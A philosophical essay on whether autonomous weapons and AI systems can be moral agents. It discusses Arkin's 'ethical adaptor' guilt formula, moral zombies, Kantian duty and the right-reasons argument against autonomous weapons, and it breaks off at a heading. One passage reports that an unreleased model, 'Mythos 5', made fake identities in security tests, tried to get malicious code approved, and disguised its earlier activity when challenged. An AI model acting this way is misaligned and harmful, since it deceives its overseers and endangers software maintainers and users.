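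If the soldier's knowledge amounts to moral judgement, then moral judgement doesn't require guilt, and a lack of guilt can't disqualify the drone. If it doesn't, the sentimentalist may have to say that the soldier isn't a moral agent. Yet an army would still put him on trial for shooting a prisoner, and few people would think his lack of remorse excused him. A sentimentalist could reply that the soldier feels pain and fear, which the drone perhaps doesn't, but this changes the requirement from moral feeling to feeling of any sort.

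### A robot with a guilt value

Gibbard identified guilt by the part it plays in human life. If he was right to do so, a machine might have guilt as a functional state, an inner state identified by what it does in a system, whether or not the machine feels anything. Engineers have tried to build such a state. IEET's *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?* cites the military writer P. W. Singer's worry that firing a missile at a tank is "just the same to a robot" as firing it at an eighty-year-old grandmother. The roboticist Ronald Arkin worked on what the Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab called "an artificial conscience". Part of it was the "ethical adaptor", which he and his colleague Patrick Ulam presented in 2009 (Arkin and Ulam, *An ethical adaptor*).

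*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes a robot that keeps a running total called guilt. Before an attack, the robot estimates the harm to civilians and their property. Afterwards, it compares the estimate with what its sensors and people on the ground report. If the harm was significantly worse than expected, it adds to the total. Criticism from its operators can also raise the total, which never falls during a mission unless an operator overrides it.

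Each weapon has a guilt threshold, and the most destructive weapons have the lowest thresholds. When the guilt total passes a weapon's threshold, the adaptor switches that weapon off for the rest of the mission. When the total reaches a maximum, the robot loses all its weapons until people have reviewed what happened, although it can still do reconnaissance.

The formula for the guilt from one attack is *a*(β − θ), where β is the weighted sum of the harms plus any amount an operator adds, θ is a threshold set for the robot, and *a* is a number that shrinks as the mission becomes more important. In the demonstration, every civilian death has a weight of 1, civilian deaths beyond what military necessity allows have a weight of 50, and excessive damage to buildings has a weight of 25. The death of anyone on the robot's own side has an infinite weight, so one such death raises the total to the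 maximum.

In one simulated mission, an unmanned helicopter bombs an enemy unit and expects no civilian harm. The bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a building. The simulation treats the deaths and the damage as underestimates of one step each. The mission is of medium importance, so *a* is 0.75, and θ and the operator's contribution play no part:

0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

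The new total is high enough to disable the bombs, so the helicopter attacks its next target with missiles. It again kills more civilians than expected, which raises the total to the maximum of 100 and disables all its weapons. Arkin and his co-authors chose the numbers arbitrarily to show that the mechanism runs, and they stress that the robot has no inner sense of guilt.

Changing the numbers shows how the mechanism differs from a conscience. On a mission of high importance, *a* is 0.5, and the same two deaths and damaged building produce only 38.5. Accepting more harm when more is at stake may be justified, but the formula discounts for importance twice, because the weights of 50 and 25 already apply only to harm beyond what military necessity allows. And if the helicopter had correctly predicted two civilian deaths that the mission's importance allowed, with no excessive damage, its guilt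 would have risen by just 1.5, because the total mostly measures how wrong the forecast was. Most people would be alarmed by a pilot who felt almost nothing about two deaths because he had predicted them accurately.

Hume would find no moral judgement, since nobody claims that the helicopter feels disapproval. Smith's account requires the agent to imagine what the victims went through, but the adaptor only counts them. The helicopter also doesn't accept any norms for guilt in Gibbard's sense, because its engineers decided when guilt would be appropriate and it can't dispute the weights they set.

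Even as a functional state, the adaptor's guilt is also only a limited imitation of human guilt. Arkin and colleagues describe guilt as specific to a particular act and as a reason to reconsider it, but their adaptor merges every act into one total, and they had not yet built the part that would reflect on the causes after a mission. People can also hold back because they foresee that they would feel guilty. The adaptor's guilt begins only after the first unexpected harm, which would be too late for the boy with the can of water. If the drone in the riverbed carries only one warhead, the adaptor could not prevent any later harm either, because the drone's only weapon would already have been used.

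The adaptor is still useful, because a robot that stops bombing after two strikes do more harm than predicted is safer than one that carries on. A simple counter of prediction errors would work just as well, though. The adaptor contributes to moral conformity. A richer functional state might come closer to guilt if it represented what each victim lost and shaped the robot's choices before it fired. Véliz disputes that this could ever be enough.

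### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves exactly like one but has no experiences. Véliz imagines "moral zombies", which give to charity, protect the vulnerable, betray their friends and commit assaults just as people do, but without feeling pain, empathy or remorse. She argues that moral zombies could not be moral agents, and that algorithms aren't moral agents either because they resemble moral zombies in certain tasks.

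Véliz's argument depends on moral understanding. Suppose you ask a zombie to get off your foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but if it has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that your pain was its reason for moving. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they have felt other pains, but the zombie has no such experience to draw on. At most, its values are items on a list with numbers attached. Véliz calls her view Humean and concludes that a being that cannot feel cannot value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons.

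She also discusses psychopaths, which makes her position more consistent than many. She accepts that they may not be full moral agents because they don't respond to moral reasons as moral reasons. She requires only sentience, which she presents as necessary but not sufficient. Psychopaths are sentient, so they aren't counterexamples. The soldier without guilt is also sentient, but he may fail a further requirement that she leaves open.

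The weak point in Véliz's argument is the step from feeling pain to understanding why it matters. A person who has never felt pain surely lacks some knowledge of what it is like. But he might still know that others try desperately to avoid it, that it can ruin their lives, and that they object when he causes it. Those facts are reasons to move his foot, and he could weigh them against other reasons. Véliz needs to show that he can't understand why pain matters without the knowledge he lacks, and the foot example mostly appeals to the reader's sense that he can't. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, who argue that a sense of justice doesn't require sentience, would disagree.

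Some of Véliz's claims about algorithms are also out of date. In 2021 she wrote that we can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. The learning drone revises its choices when someone raises an objection, and current language models often do the same. She could reply that this is still only indirect programming. But she would then be relying on the lack of feeling to show that the response isn't genuine, so she couldn't also use the lack of genuine responses as separate evidence.

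Véliz also argues that, in practice, treating algorithms as moral agents will let their designers and owners escape blame for the harm they cause. That is a strong reason for courts to keep holding people responsible, but it doesn't show that no machine could be a moral agent. A general remains responsible for a massacre he ordered even though the soldiers who carried it out are moral agents too. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, two pioneers of machine ethics, treat the two issues separately in Poulsen, Byford and colleagues' *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019). They think a machine can make ethical decisions and act on them without being a full ethical agent, and they want the humans who built it to bear the blame.

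### Remorse and a life of one's own

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In his main example, Adam has to decide whether doctors should keep treating his father, who is in a coma and whose organs could save three people. Adam asks an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, follows its advice, and sleeps soundly. Sparrow finds this foolish and shallow, though he sees nothing wrong with using an app to work out a mortgage. Sparrow argues that anyone competent can do a calculation for someone else, but a moral decision belongs to the person who faces it. If Adam comes to regret the choice, he is the one who will feel remorse, whatever the app advised.

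Sparrow, drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, infers that a machine can't face a moral decision. The drone's choice would be its own only if it made sense to say that guilt had blighted its life, or that forgiveness had transformed it. People can say such things about the frightened soldier, but Sparrow struggles to imagine saying them about a machine, because it lacks the kind of life, body and face that let people distinguish real remorse from a show of it. He thinks more output from the machine wouldn't help, since people could always doubt whether it reflected what was going on inside.

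Sparrow has identified something that people value in one another, and it explains why a letter of apology written by a drone's software would insult the boy's mother. But in the example of Adam, a man hands over a decision he should have made himself. The example shows what is wrong with Adam, and perhaps with a commander who launches a drone to avoid deciding. It doesn't show that the app gave bad advice or that only a human could decide well. Sparrow's requirement of an expressive face and body also fits poorly with the case of people who are almost completely paralysed, whose remorse is just as real even though it is hard to see. He can answer that these people, unlike the drone, have had human lives.

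Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, replies directly to Sparrow. She accepts that ethics is too complex for us to assume moral machines are possible. But she challenges some of his premises, tries to draw different intuitions from his thought experiments, and defends a cautious optimism. Much of Sparrow's case depends on readers sharing his intuitions, so a reader who thinks Adam was sensible to seek the best advice available has little reason to accept the rest of it.

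### Judging by appearances

Sparrow thinks that people see emotions in one another's faces and don't usually infer them from evidence. In *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, Coeckelbergh (2009) starts from a similar observation but takes a more welcoming view of machines. He points out that nobody can inspect another person's mind, and that even a criminal court has to go by how the accused appears to have acted. He proposes treating robots the same way. A robot that appears to have the relevant mental states has "virtual" moral agency, and people may hold it virtually responsible, to the extent that it appears similar to them. In *Moral appearances* (2010), he applies the idea to emotion and suggests that robots that learned to appear to have emotions could be "quasi-moral".

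People could apply this definition without first solving the problem of machine consciousness, and it describes fairly well how they already treat dogs. Coeckelbergh thinks some impressions are more adequate than others, and he recommends only virtual blame for virtual agents.

Judging weapons by how they appear would be easy to abuse, though. A soldier's tears over the boy are some evidence about the soldier, because nobody designed him to weep. A manufacturer could make a drone appear more moral by giving it a trembling voice for reporting civilian deaths, without changing its decisions about whom to attack. People might also see a careful drone as nothing but a machine because it has no face and circles at 3,000 metres. Appearances may be all that people have to go on with one another, but they can also judge a weapon by its design, its test records and what it did last time.

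### Mercy, fear and rage

Even if a weapon without feelings isn't a moral agent, it might still be better to send one into the riverbed than a soldier, because soldiers' feelings don't always lead them to act decently. A soldier may shoot the surrendering man out of fear, or out of rage if the mortar has just killed his friend. In March 1968, American soldiers whose company had recently lost men to mines and booby traps killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Arkin hypothesizes that machines could eventually fight more humanely than people do, and their freedom from fear is one reason to take this seriously. A drone can wait for a second look at the boy's can, since nobody dies if the drone is shot down while it waits.

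Feelings also stopped some of the killing at My Lai. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, was appalled by what he saw, so he landed between the soldiers and a group of fleeing villagers and got the villagers out. Drones without feelings would not panic, but they would not intervene as Thompson did either, unless their designers had found another way for them to refuse a criminal order.

Mercy can also go further than the law requires. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, described seeing an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target. Orwell admitted that he was a poor shot, but wrote that he held his fire partly because a man holding up his trousers was visibly a fellow creature. Arkin and colleagues contend that a robot that strictly obeys the laws of war shows compassion, because the laws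 already contain a good deal of it. That compassion protects the wounded man and the boy, but it doesn't extend to the soldier Orwell chose not to shoot.

If a drone spared everyone the law protects, that would probably be worth losing some mercy towards people whom soldiers may lawfully kill. Civilians and prisoners have the stronger claim, and mercy is unreliable. A soldier who took pity on a man firing a mortar might leave him free to kill a family in the village. Engineers also couldn't easily write a rule that reproduces the sympathy Orwell felt for the man holding up his trousers. Once the enemy learned that drones spared men who did this, many soldiers would do it to avoid being shot.

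## Definitions that require desire, will or the right reasons

The soldier without guilt has no moral feelings, but he wants a quiet career. Some philosophers think that desires and intentions make someone a moral agent, so they can count him as one whether or not he feels remorse. Others ask whether he does the right thing for the right reasons, and he does badly by that standard. Whether the learning drone meets either standard depends on what counts as a desire or a reason.

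### Hume on what moves people to act

Apart from his claim about moral feeling, Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that reason is "the slave of the passions". A person can use reason to learn what is true and what his actions will cause, but reason never moves him to act by itself. Two gunners may both believe that a shell will kill a boy. The one who wants the boy to live holds his fire, and the one who wants only to clear the riverbed shoots. Hume would trace the difference to what they want, since their beliefs are the same.

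Sparks explains in *Machines and Moral Judgment* that philosophers often put this in terms of "direction of fit". A belief is supposed to match the world, whereas a desire is directed at changing it. Moral judgements seem to do both. Someone who judges that she must not shoot a prisoner is trying to judge correctly, and her judgement also tends to stop her from shooting. If Hume was right, the judgement can stop her only with the help of a desire. A machine without desires could then know everything about right and wrong without being moved to act on it.

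Many philosophers reject Hume's claim. A sentry at the end of a night watch may want only to lie down, yet stay on his feet because he believes he ought to. A follower of Hume will answer that the sentry must also want to do his duty, or he would lie down. That may be true, but "want" then means whatever state combines with a belief to explain what he did. Hume himself thought that some desires are so calm that people mistake them for reason. If a desire needn't feel like a craving, it is less obvious that a machine can't have one.

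### Johnson's test for computers

Deborah Johnson, an American specialist in computer ethics, argued in 2006 that computers are "moral entities" but not moral agents. She started from a widely held account of what separates an action from a mere movement. Roughly, a moral agent's behaviour has to meet five conditions:

1. The agent has mental states, including beliefs and desires, that lead her to intend to act.
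2. She does something outwardly, such as moving her hand.
3. Her mental states cause what she does.
4. What she does has an effect on the world.
5. The effect falls on someone who can be helped or harmed.

The learning drone does things that affect people who can be harmed. But Johnson objected that a computer has no intentions of its own, and so no mental states that could cause its behaviour in the right way. She connected intending with freedom, and she did not accept that being hard to predict makes a computer free in this sense.

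She didn't think computers were morally neutral, though. She called them moral entities because designers build their intentions into them and users add their own, so when something goes wrong, people should examine the designer, the user and the machine together. The term fits the landmine. Nobody accuses a mine of murder, but making one that can't tell a soldier from a child is worse than making one that switches itself off after a month.

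Johnson's conditions include beliefs and desires, a requirement that Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes as the standard view of agency. This view owes much to the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that a person's reason for acting consists of a favourable attitude towards something and a belief about how to achieve it. The view also sensibly counts the soldier without guilt as a moral agent, though he is not an admirable one. He wants his career, believes that shooting a prisoner would end it, and intends to hold his fire.

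### Is a goal a desire?

The obvious reply to Johnson is that the learning drone has a goal, and that a goal that steers behaviour is a functional desire. The philosopher Christian List defines an intentional agent in roughly this way. As Fourie summarises him, such an agent represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on both. List thinks that firms, courts and states meet this definition. People can often predict what a car company will do by treating market share as what it wants, without supposing that the company feels any desire.

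This definition of desire may be too broad, because it implies that a thermostat wants the room to be warm. The American psychologist William James suggested a stricter test, by which something has a desire if its goal stays fixed while its means change. Iron filings move towards a magnet, but if a card is in the way, they press against it and never go round it. Romeo, by contrast, climbs a wall to reach Juliet. The landmine has no desires by this test, since it does nothing about a person who steps over it. The learning drone does have them if it flies round a smoke screen to keep the mortar in sight.

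AI systems already show this kind of persistence. Fourie cites a report by Britain's AI Security Institute on cyber-security tests of Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic had not released. While pursuing its programmed goal, the model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to talk one maintainer into approving malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. This behaviour would be hard to describe without saying what the model was trying to achieve.

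Johnson could accept all of this and still say that the drone only behaves as if it wanted something. Manuel Velasquez, a philosopher of business, makes this objection about corporations. He argues that people have real intentions because they have conscious minds, while a company has them only by analogy or legal convention. Enactivists, a group of philosophers and cognitive scientists, tie agency to life. An organism has to keep itself alive, so some outcomes are good or bad for it by its own standards. Two researchers who applied this test concluded that current language models are not agents.

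These objections raise a different question, however. Hume said that desires matter because they move people to act, and a functional desire does that. If Johnson requires consciousness or a life that can go well or badly, she needs to explain why an action can be right or wrong only if the agent has them. Véliz at least tries to explain this for feeling. Every moral agent so far has been alive and conscious, but that doesn't show that moral agents must be, since they have also shared traits that morality doesn't require, such as having parents.

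But the reply to Johnson doesn't show that the drone is a moral agent. A heat-seeking missile corrects its course towards an engine, so by James's test it has something like a very simple desire. A cat has desires too, but we don't hold it morally responsible for what it does, so desire is at most one of several conditions for moral agency.

Sparks thinks that moral judgement also requires "reflective distance", the ability to stand back and ask whether a goal is worth having. The soldier without guilt could still ask himself whether a quiet career is worth what he does for it. Engineers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a formula called a reward function scores the results of the system's actions and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A reward function resembles a motivating goal, but a system with a fixed one cannot ask whether high scores are worth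 having.

### Acting from duty

Kant thought that people who do the right thing only because they want something deserve no moral credit for it. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he described a shopkeeper who charges children the same price as everyone else because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper acts in accordance with duty but not from duty, so his action is right but lacks what Kant called moral worth. The same is true of the soldier without guilt, who spares prisoners to help his career.

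Kant then considered a kind man who enjoys making other people happy. He thought the man deserved praise and encouragement, but that his kindness has no moral worth either, because it depends on an inclination he happens to have. If grief then destroys the man's sympathy and he goes on helping people solely because it is his duty, Kant says his actions have moral worth for the first time. Many readers have found it chilling that Kant's example of a morally worthy person is someone who feels nothing for the people he helps, but on this view a drone's lack of pity for the boy would not count against it.

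Nor does a lack of competing desires. Kant held that the moral law binds all rational beings, not just humans. He contrasted humans with a "holy will", such as God's, which has no inclinations that could conflict with the law. A holy will always does what is right, so it doesn't need to be told what it ought to do. People experience the law as a command because part of them would rather do something else.

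A drone resembles Kant's holy will in having no fear and no career to protect, but the same is true of a rifle. Kant thought that everything in nature works according to laws, and that only a rational being can act according to its idea of a law. The landmine and the drone with fixed rules have no idea of the laws that govern them. To act from duty, the learning drone would have to recognise that something is required of it, and do it for that reason.

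Kant gave feeling a role in morality, which makes his position harder for machines to satisfy. He thought that a person who recognises the moral law comes to feel respect for it, and he later wrote that a human being wholly incapable of moral feeling would be morally dead. But he was describing creatures who need something to set against their fear and greed, so a rational being without fear or greed might not need the same feeling. He also used "desire" very broadly, for a being's power to bring things about by representing them, and in that sense even a holy will has desire.

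Acting from duty is hard to verify, which is a serious drawback in a standard for judging weapons. Kant admitted that nobody can be certain that an action was done from duty, even one of their own, because hidden self-interest may have motivated it. An inspector would therefore have little hope of establishing that a drone had acted from duty.

### Principles that others installed

For Kant, a self-governing person follows the moral law because her own reason endorses it, not because someone else imposed it. A weapon whose principles came from a contractor seems unable to meet this condition. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, argues that autonomous weapons are not full ethical agents because their coding restricts them.

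In 2009, the Canadian philosopher Ryan Tonkens raised a further problem for anyone who wants to build a Kantian machine. If the machine isn't free, it only behaves as a Kantian agent would, and its makers have failed to build what they wanted. If it is free, it is a rational being, and Kant forbids people to treat a rational being merely as a means. Its makers would then have violated the moral law they built it to follow, because they produced it to serve their own purposes.

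*Robot warfare* (Madock, 2024) describes a similar paradox for weapons. Armies want autonomous weapons partly because nobody has to worry about a weapon's welfare. But if a weapon could reason about morality as well as a human, Madock thinks it would deserve the same consideration as a human soldier. Sending it into danger would then be no better than sending the soldier, so the army would gain nothing by using it.

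Both arguments give reasons not to build such a machine, but they don't show that it couldn't be a moral agent. A farmer who has a son only for his labor wrongs him, but the son is still a moral agent. Madock's paradox also assumes that anything that can reason morally is a moral patient, a being that can be wronged. Someone who thinks that only beings with feelings can be wronged would deny this. On that view, a drone might reason well about other people's lives without having any welfare of its own.

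The remaining complaint is that the drone got its principles from someone else, but people do too. A child doesn't choose her first principles, and an army works hard to shape its recruits. If principles acquired from other people ruled out self-government, nobody would be self-governing. Most people think that a grown woman governs herself if she can examine what her parents taught her and reject some of it. The drone with fixed rules can't do this, but the learning drone can at least revise its reasons when someone raises an objection.

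The drone does judge objections by standards that its training also installed, but people can be in a similar position. A woman who abandons her parents' religion because it makes people cruel may well have learned from her parents that cruelty is wrong. A more important difference is that parents usually expect a child to make up her own mind eventually, whereas a weapon's designers may permanently prevent it from changing some principles. They would have good reason to, because a drone that changed its principles whenever it heard a fluent argument would be gullible rather than self-governing, and the enemy might talk it out of protecting prisoners.

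People of firm principle also refuse to reconsider certain questions in the middle of a battle. A soldier who won't even consider shooting prisoners still governs herself, as long as she understands why the rule is worth keeping. A drone with a rule it can't change could govern itself too, if it could work out the reasons for the rule and would have adopted it anyway. Kant would want the drone to endorse the rule because a rational being could accept that rule as a law for everyone. The origin of the drone's principles doesn't disqualify it, but engineers would have to show much more than that it can revise an answer. A drone that governed itself would also sometimes refuse an order, and few armies would buy one that did.

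### The right-reasons argument

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published an argument against autonomous weapons that doesn't depend on the weapons making mistakes. They also doubted that anyone could write moral judgement down as rules, but this argument is meant to work even if the weapon decides as well as a human would. It goes roughly like this:

1. Whoever decides matters of life and death in war must act for the right reasons.
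2. An autonomous weapon decides matters of life and death.
3. To act for a reason, one needs certain mental states, and machines cannot have them.
4. Therefore an autonomous weapon cannot act for the right reasons.
5. Therefore there is a strong moral objection to deploying one, however well it decides.

Purves and his colleagues accept that other considerations could outweigh the objection, for instance if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do. But the objection would never disappear, unlike an objection about poor sensors, which better sensors would remove.

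Purves and his colleagues use just war theory, the tradition of thought about when and how it is right to fight, to support the requirement to act for the right reasons. Under this theory, a country needs the right intention to go to war, so a country that repels an invasion only because it wants an excuse to seize its neighbour's oilfields does wrong even though it has a just cause. They extend the requirement to everyone who makes life-and-death decisions during the war, and defend the extension with an example of two imaginary soldiers.

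The first is a racist who joins a just war because he hates the enemy's race. He kills many enemy soldiers and never breaks the rules of war. Most people would be uneasy about sending him, and Purves and his colleagues think this is because he kills for the wrong reasons. The second is a sociopath, a case that *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) quotes at length. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he doesn't see harm to others as a reason not to do something. He joins up, perhaps because he loves following orders, and he too obeys the rules of distinction and proportionality. Purves and his colleagues argue that if it would be wrong to send him, it would also be wrong to send an autonomous weapon. They accept that every army has some sociopaths, but they think a policy of sending large numbers of them would be much worse.

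The comparison is inexact because the sociopath has a reason for what he does, though not a moral one, since he loves following orders. The machine is supposed to have no reasons of any kind. His case therefore shows at most that people object to a killer without moral reasons. There is also a simpler explanation for the unease. Anyone who meets a racist with a rifle will expect him to break the rules eventually. The example stipulates that he never does, but readers can't easily set aside an expectation that serves them well in ordinary life. If the unease comes from this expectation, it is a worry about future behaviour and wouldn't apply to a weapon that had proved reliable.

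### Why a machine is supposed to have no reasons

Purves and his colleagues consider two theories of what it is to act for a reason, to try to avoid relying on a single controversial one. On Davidson's account, a soldier holds his fire for a reason if he wants to spare the boy and believes that holding his fire will do so. Purves and his colleagues think machines have neither beliefs nor desires and so can't act for reasons in this sense.

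On the other account, acting for a reason means taking some fact to count in favour of the action. The soldier sees that the man has surrendered, takes this as a reason not to shoot, and so doesn't shoot. T. M. Scanlon explains "taking as a reason" as a belief-like attitude about what counts as a reason. Mark Schroeder explains it as a kind of salience, in which certain facts strike a person and keep coming to mind when she thinks about the action. Purves and his colleagues say that AI can't have either attitude.

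Both accounts exclude machines only on the assumption that a functional belief, desire or attitude isn't a real one, and neither account supplies that assumption. On Davidson's account, the drone can act for a reason if its goal of sparing people who surrender counts as a desire and its classification of the man counts as a belief. It also comes close to taking a fact about the man as a reason if that fact regularly tips its decision and it can cite the fact and reconsider how much weight to give it.

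In 2015, Purves and his colleagues imagined weapons that were expert at choosing targets, useless at everything else and unable to hold a conversation, which made this assumption easier to accept. It seems natural to say that such a weapon has no attitudes, but less natural to say so of the learning drone, which can explain its choice and reconsider it. But Purves and his colleagues intended their claim to hold for every future machine, so a defender could say that the ability to converse makes no difference.

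Sparrow had assumed the opposite in 2007. In an early paper on killer robots, he imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of surrendered soldiers for reasons of its own, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would be too burdensome. Madock also thinks that machines, strictly speaking, do have reasons, although he expects those reasons to be unlike ours and hard to discover. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* adds that a useful military robot would have to distinguish combatants from civilians as soldiers do, and correct its mistakes. If any of this is right, an autonomous weapon could act for bad reasons, as Sparrow's aircraft does, and perhaps for good ones.

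Purves and his colleagues accept that the argument, oddly, raises an objection to a smarter landmine that doesn't apply to an ordinary one. An ordinary mine doesn't choose whom to kill, so it can't violate a requirement about how to choose. A smarter mine that spared civilians would be choosing, but without the right reasons. They add that the smarter mine might still be better overall because it would kill fewer civilians. That conclusion is surely sensible, but it suggests that the missing reasons matter little compared with the lives saved.

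### Must everyone who kills have the right reasons?

The shortest reply is Simpson's four-page paper in *Res Publica*, *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024). Simpson concludes that there is very good reason to think the argument is unsound. He addresses only the claim that deploying the weapons would be wrong in principle, even if they decided as well as people. His conclusion therefore doesn't defend weapons that decide badly, or answer objections about unreliable sensors or unpredictable software.

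Most critics have attacked the requirement to act for the right reasons. Dombrovszki thinks it applies to the leaders who take a country to war but not to the soldiers who fight. Soldiers act under orders, and he finds it plausible that a commander's right intention is enough. He also says that autonomous weapons resemble sociopaths by design, since armies want a weapon that follows directions precisely and has no moral sense. He concedes that his points weaken the argument but may not refute it.

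Dombrovszki's point about orders works better for a pilot ordered to bomb a bridge than for the drone in the riverbed. The commander may have had good reasons for launching the drone, but she didn't know about the man with raised hands, so her reasons can't settle what to do about him. Pointing out that armies want a weapon without a moral sense also doesn't answer the objection that they shouldn't want one.

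Dombrovszki's argument about driverless cars is stronger. A car may also have to choose whom to hit, so if machines must never make life-and-death decisions without the right reasons, driverless cars seem wrong too. Purves and his colleagues answer that cars have a peaceful purpose and will seldom face such choices. Dombrovszki replies that enemy combatants are legitimate targets in a just war, so the comparison should count only accidental killings of civilians, which makes the difference in numbers between weapons and cars smaller. Purves and his colleagues are willing to accept that perhaps no autonomous system is fit to make such decisions.

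Madock asks readers to imagine that nations agree to fight a war entirely with machines, in an area without civilians, and that everyone respects the result. Nobody dies, so he thinks such a war must be permissible. But the machines don't act for the right reasons, so the right-reasons argument implies that deploying them would be wrong. Madock concludes that the lack of right reasons is a regrettable feature of these weapons but not what makes war wrong, which is that people suffer and die. He says that he isn't recommending autonomous weapons and that such a war is unlikely.

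His example doesn't quite work against this argument, because the requirement covers decisions about life and death, and a machine that destroys another machine on an empty plain isn't making one. Purves and his colleagues could agree that the war is permissible and still object to the drone in the riverbed, whose choice concerns a man and a boy.

*Deploying Racist Soldiers* (2018) raises a deeper objection, that Purves and his colleagues confuse what makes an agent morally good with what makes an act morally good. A man who gives a friend flowers only to make her boyfriend jealous is being spiteful. That counts against his character, but it would be strange to conclude that she should not have received any flowers. Likewise, the racist soldier is a bad man, but it doesn't follow that he did wrong when he stopped an invader from burning a village. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because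 a motive can change which act someone performs. Giving flowers out of spite and giving them out of generosity are different acts, even if they look the same. Still, the distinction explains how people can be appalled by the racist soldier and glad that he saved the village.

### Soldiers have bad reasons too

Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, compares the weapon with the soldiers who would otherwise be sent. Those soldiers are likely to act for the right reasons, but nobody can guarantee it, and some will kill out of hatred or for revenge. Young thinks it is morally preferable to send the weapon, because an autonomous weapon that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either.

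This depends on how one weighs good and bad motives. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 of every 100 killings by soldiers have good motives and five come from hatred, while a weapon's killings have no motive at all. If a good motive counts for a killing as much as a bad one counts against it, the soldiers' killings are much better overall. The weapon's are better only if a hateful motive counts more than nineteen times as much as a good one. That weighting isn't absurd, because the family of a man killed for his race can still object, however decent the other nineteen soldiers were. But Young's preference depends on some such weighting. It also assumes that having no reasons is better than having bad ones, and Purves and his colleagues regard the absence of reasons as a wrong in itself.

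Young concedes that ideal soldiers, who always act for the right reasons, would be preferable to the weapon if reasons were all that mattered. He adds that this preference might give way if sending the weapon would save human lives. He also considers whether a weapon's behaviour directly expresses its commander's reasons for deploying it, and decides that this would not be a good reason to prefer regular or even ideal troops. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle. Madock suggests that on such a view the weapon might be a product of the people behind it rather than an independent agent.

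Another argument for sending the weapon is that it protects soldiers from guilt as well as physical harm. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2022) points out that young adults carry much of the moral burden of their country's wars. Being guilty is bad for the guilty person, so a state benefits its soldiers by sending reliable machines instead. The argument is stronger on Young's assumptions, because sending a machine also prevents killings that soldiers would have committed out of hatred.

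*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) rejects this kind of comparison. Like Türk, it objects that machines have no conception of the value of life, and it argues that this matters even though soldiers are far from ideal. A soldier who kills from hatred has abused an understanding of that value that he had, or could have had, whereas a machine never had one. This is a real difference, but it is hard to see why the person in the line of fire should prefer to be killed by such a soldier.

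### What the surrendering man is owed

Suppose the man with raised hands is the only person in range, and three of the five agents spare him. The frightened soldier does so out of pity, and the soldier without guilt does so to avoid a court martial. The learning drone detects that the man has surrendered and holds its fire, without caring whether he lives.

The man gets what he is owed in all three cases. He had a right not to be attacked after he surrendered, and nobody attacked him. He had no right to be pitied, just as a creditor has no right to be repaid gladly. Sparing him is just as right, and worth just as much to him, when the agent doesn't care about him. The frightened soldier still deserves more credit than the drone, and Kant would give the highest praise to a soldier who spared the man because it was his duty, but these are judgements about the agents.

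Killing, which is what Purves and his colleagues were writing about, may seem different. Suppose the drone kills the man who is still firing, because his shells are landing on the village. If a soldier had killed him out of racial hatred, people would say that something had gone wrong even though the target was lawful. But the man would have suffered no less if the soldier had had better motives. The problem is mostly the soldier's hatred, which the drone doesn't have. One could still object that nobody thought about this particular man before he died, but the same objection applies to artillery crews, who shell positions they can't see.

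Reasons also matter because they affect what happens to the next man who surrenders. The soldier without guilt spares prisoners only as long as he expects someone to find out if he doesn't. If his colonel lets it be known that he wants no prisoners and that nobody will ask questions, the soldier has no reason left to spare them. A drone that held its fire merely because its rifle detector failed when the man raised his arms would be just as unreliable, and might shoot the next man who surrendered by waving a white shirt. A drone that held its fire because the man had surrendered, and that would also have recognised the shirt as surrender, would be safer to surrender to than the soldier, even though neither cares about the man.

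## Morality as following rules

Under one definition of morality, an agent is moral if its conduct obeys the right rules, even if it feels no guilt, wants nothing and does not act for the right reasons. An inspector could check whether a drone follows the rules without settling whether it feels anything. The drone with fixed rules did badly under most of the earlier definitions but might do well under this one.

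Somebody still has to decide which rules are right. In war the usual choices are distinction and proportionality, because states have already accepted them and they apply whether a human or a machine does the fighting. Noto La Diega (2018), in *The Artificial Conscience of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, adds military necessity, which permits only as much force as it takes to win the war. He thinks autonomous weapons cannot comply with any of the three and wants states to ban them.

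"Obeys" is ambiguous too, because it can mean conforming to a rule or following it. A landmine that only soldiers ever step on has broken no rule about civilians, but it hasn't applied one either. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman 2024) borrows an account from the philosopher Paul Boghossian, on which someone follows a rule only if he accepts it and his acceptance explains what he does. Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy, gives the example of typing in his office with his shoes on. He conforms to an imaginary rule requiring shoes at the computer, but he isn't following it. The landmine would likewise conform to the rule about civilians only by accident. A program that looks up a rule before each attack, and fires or holds its fire according to the answer, comes closer to following it, at least if storing a rule and acting on it counts as accepting it.

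### Lawful and still wrong

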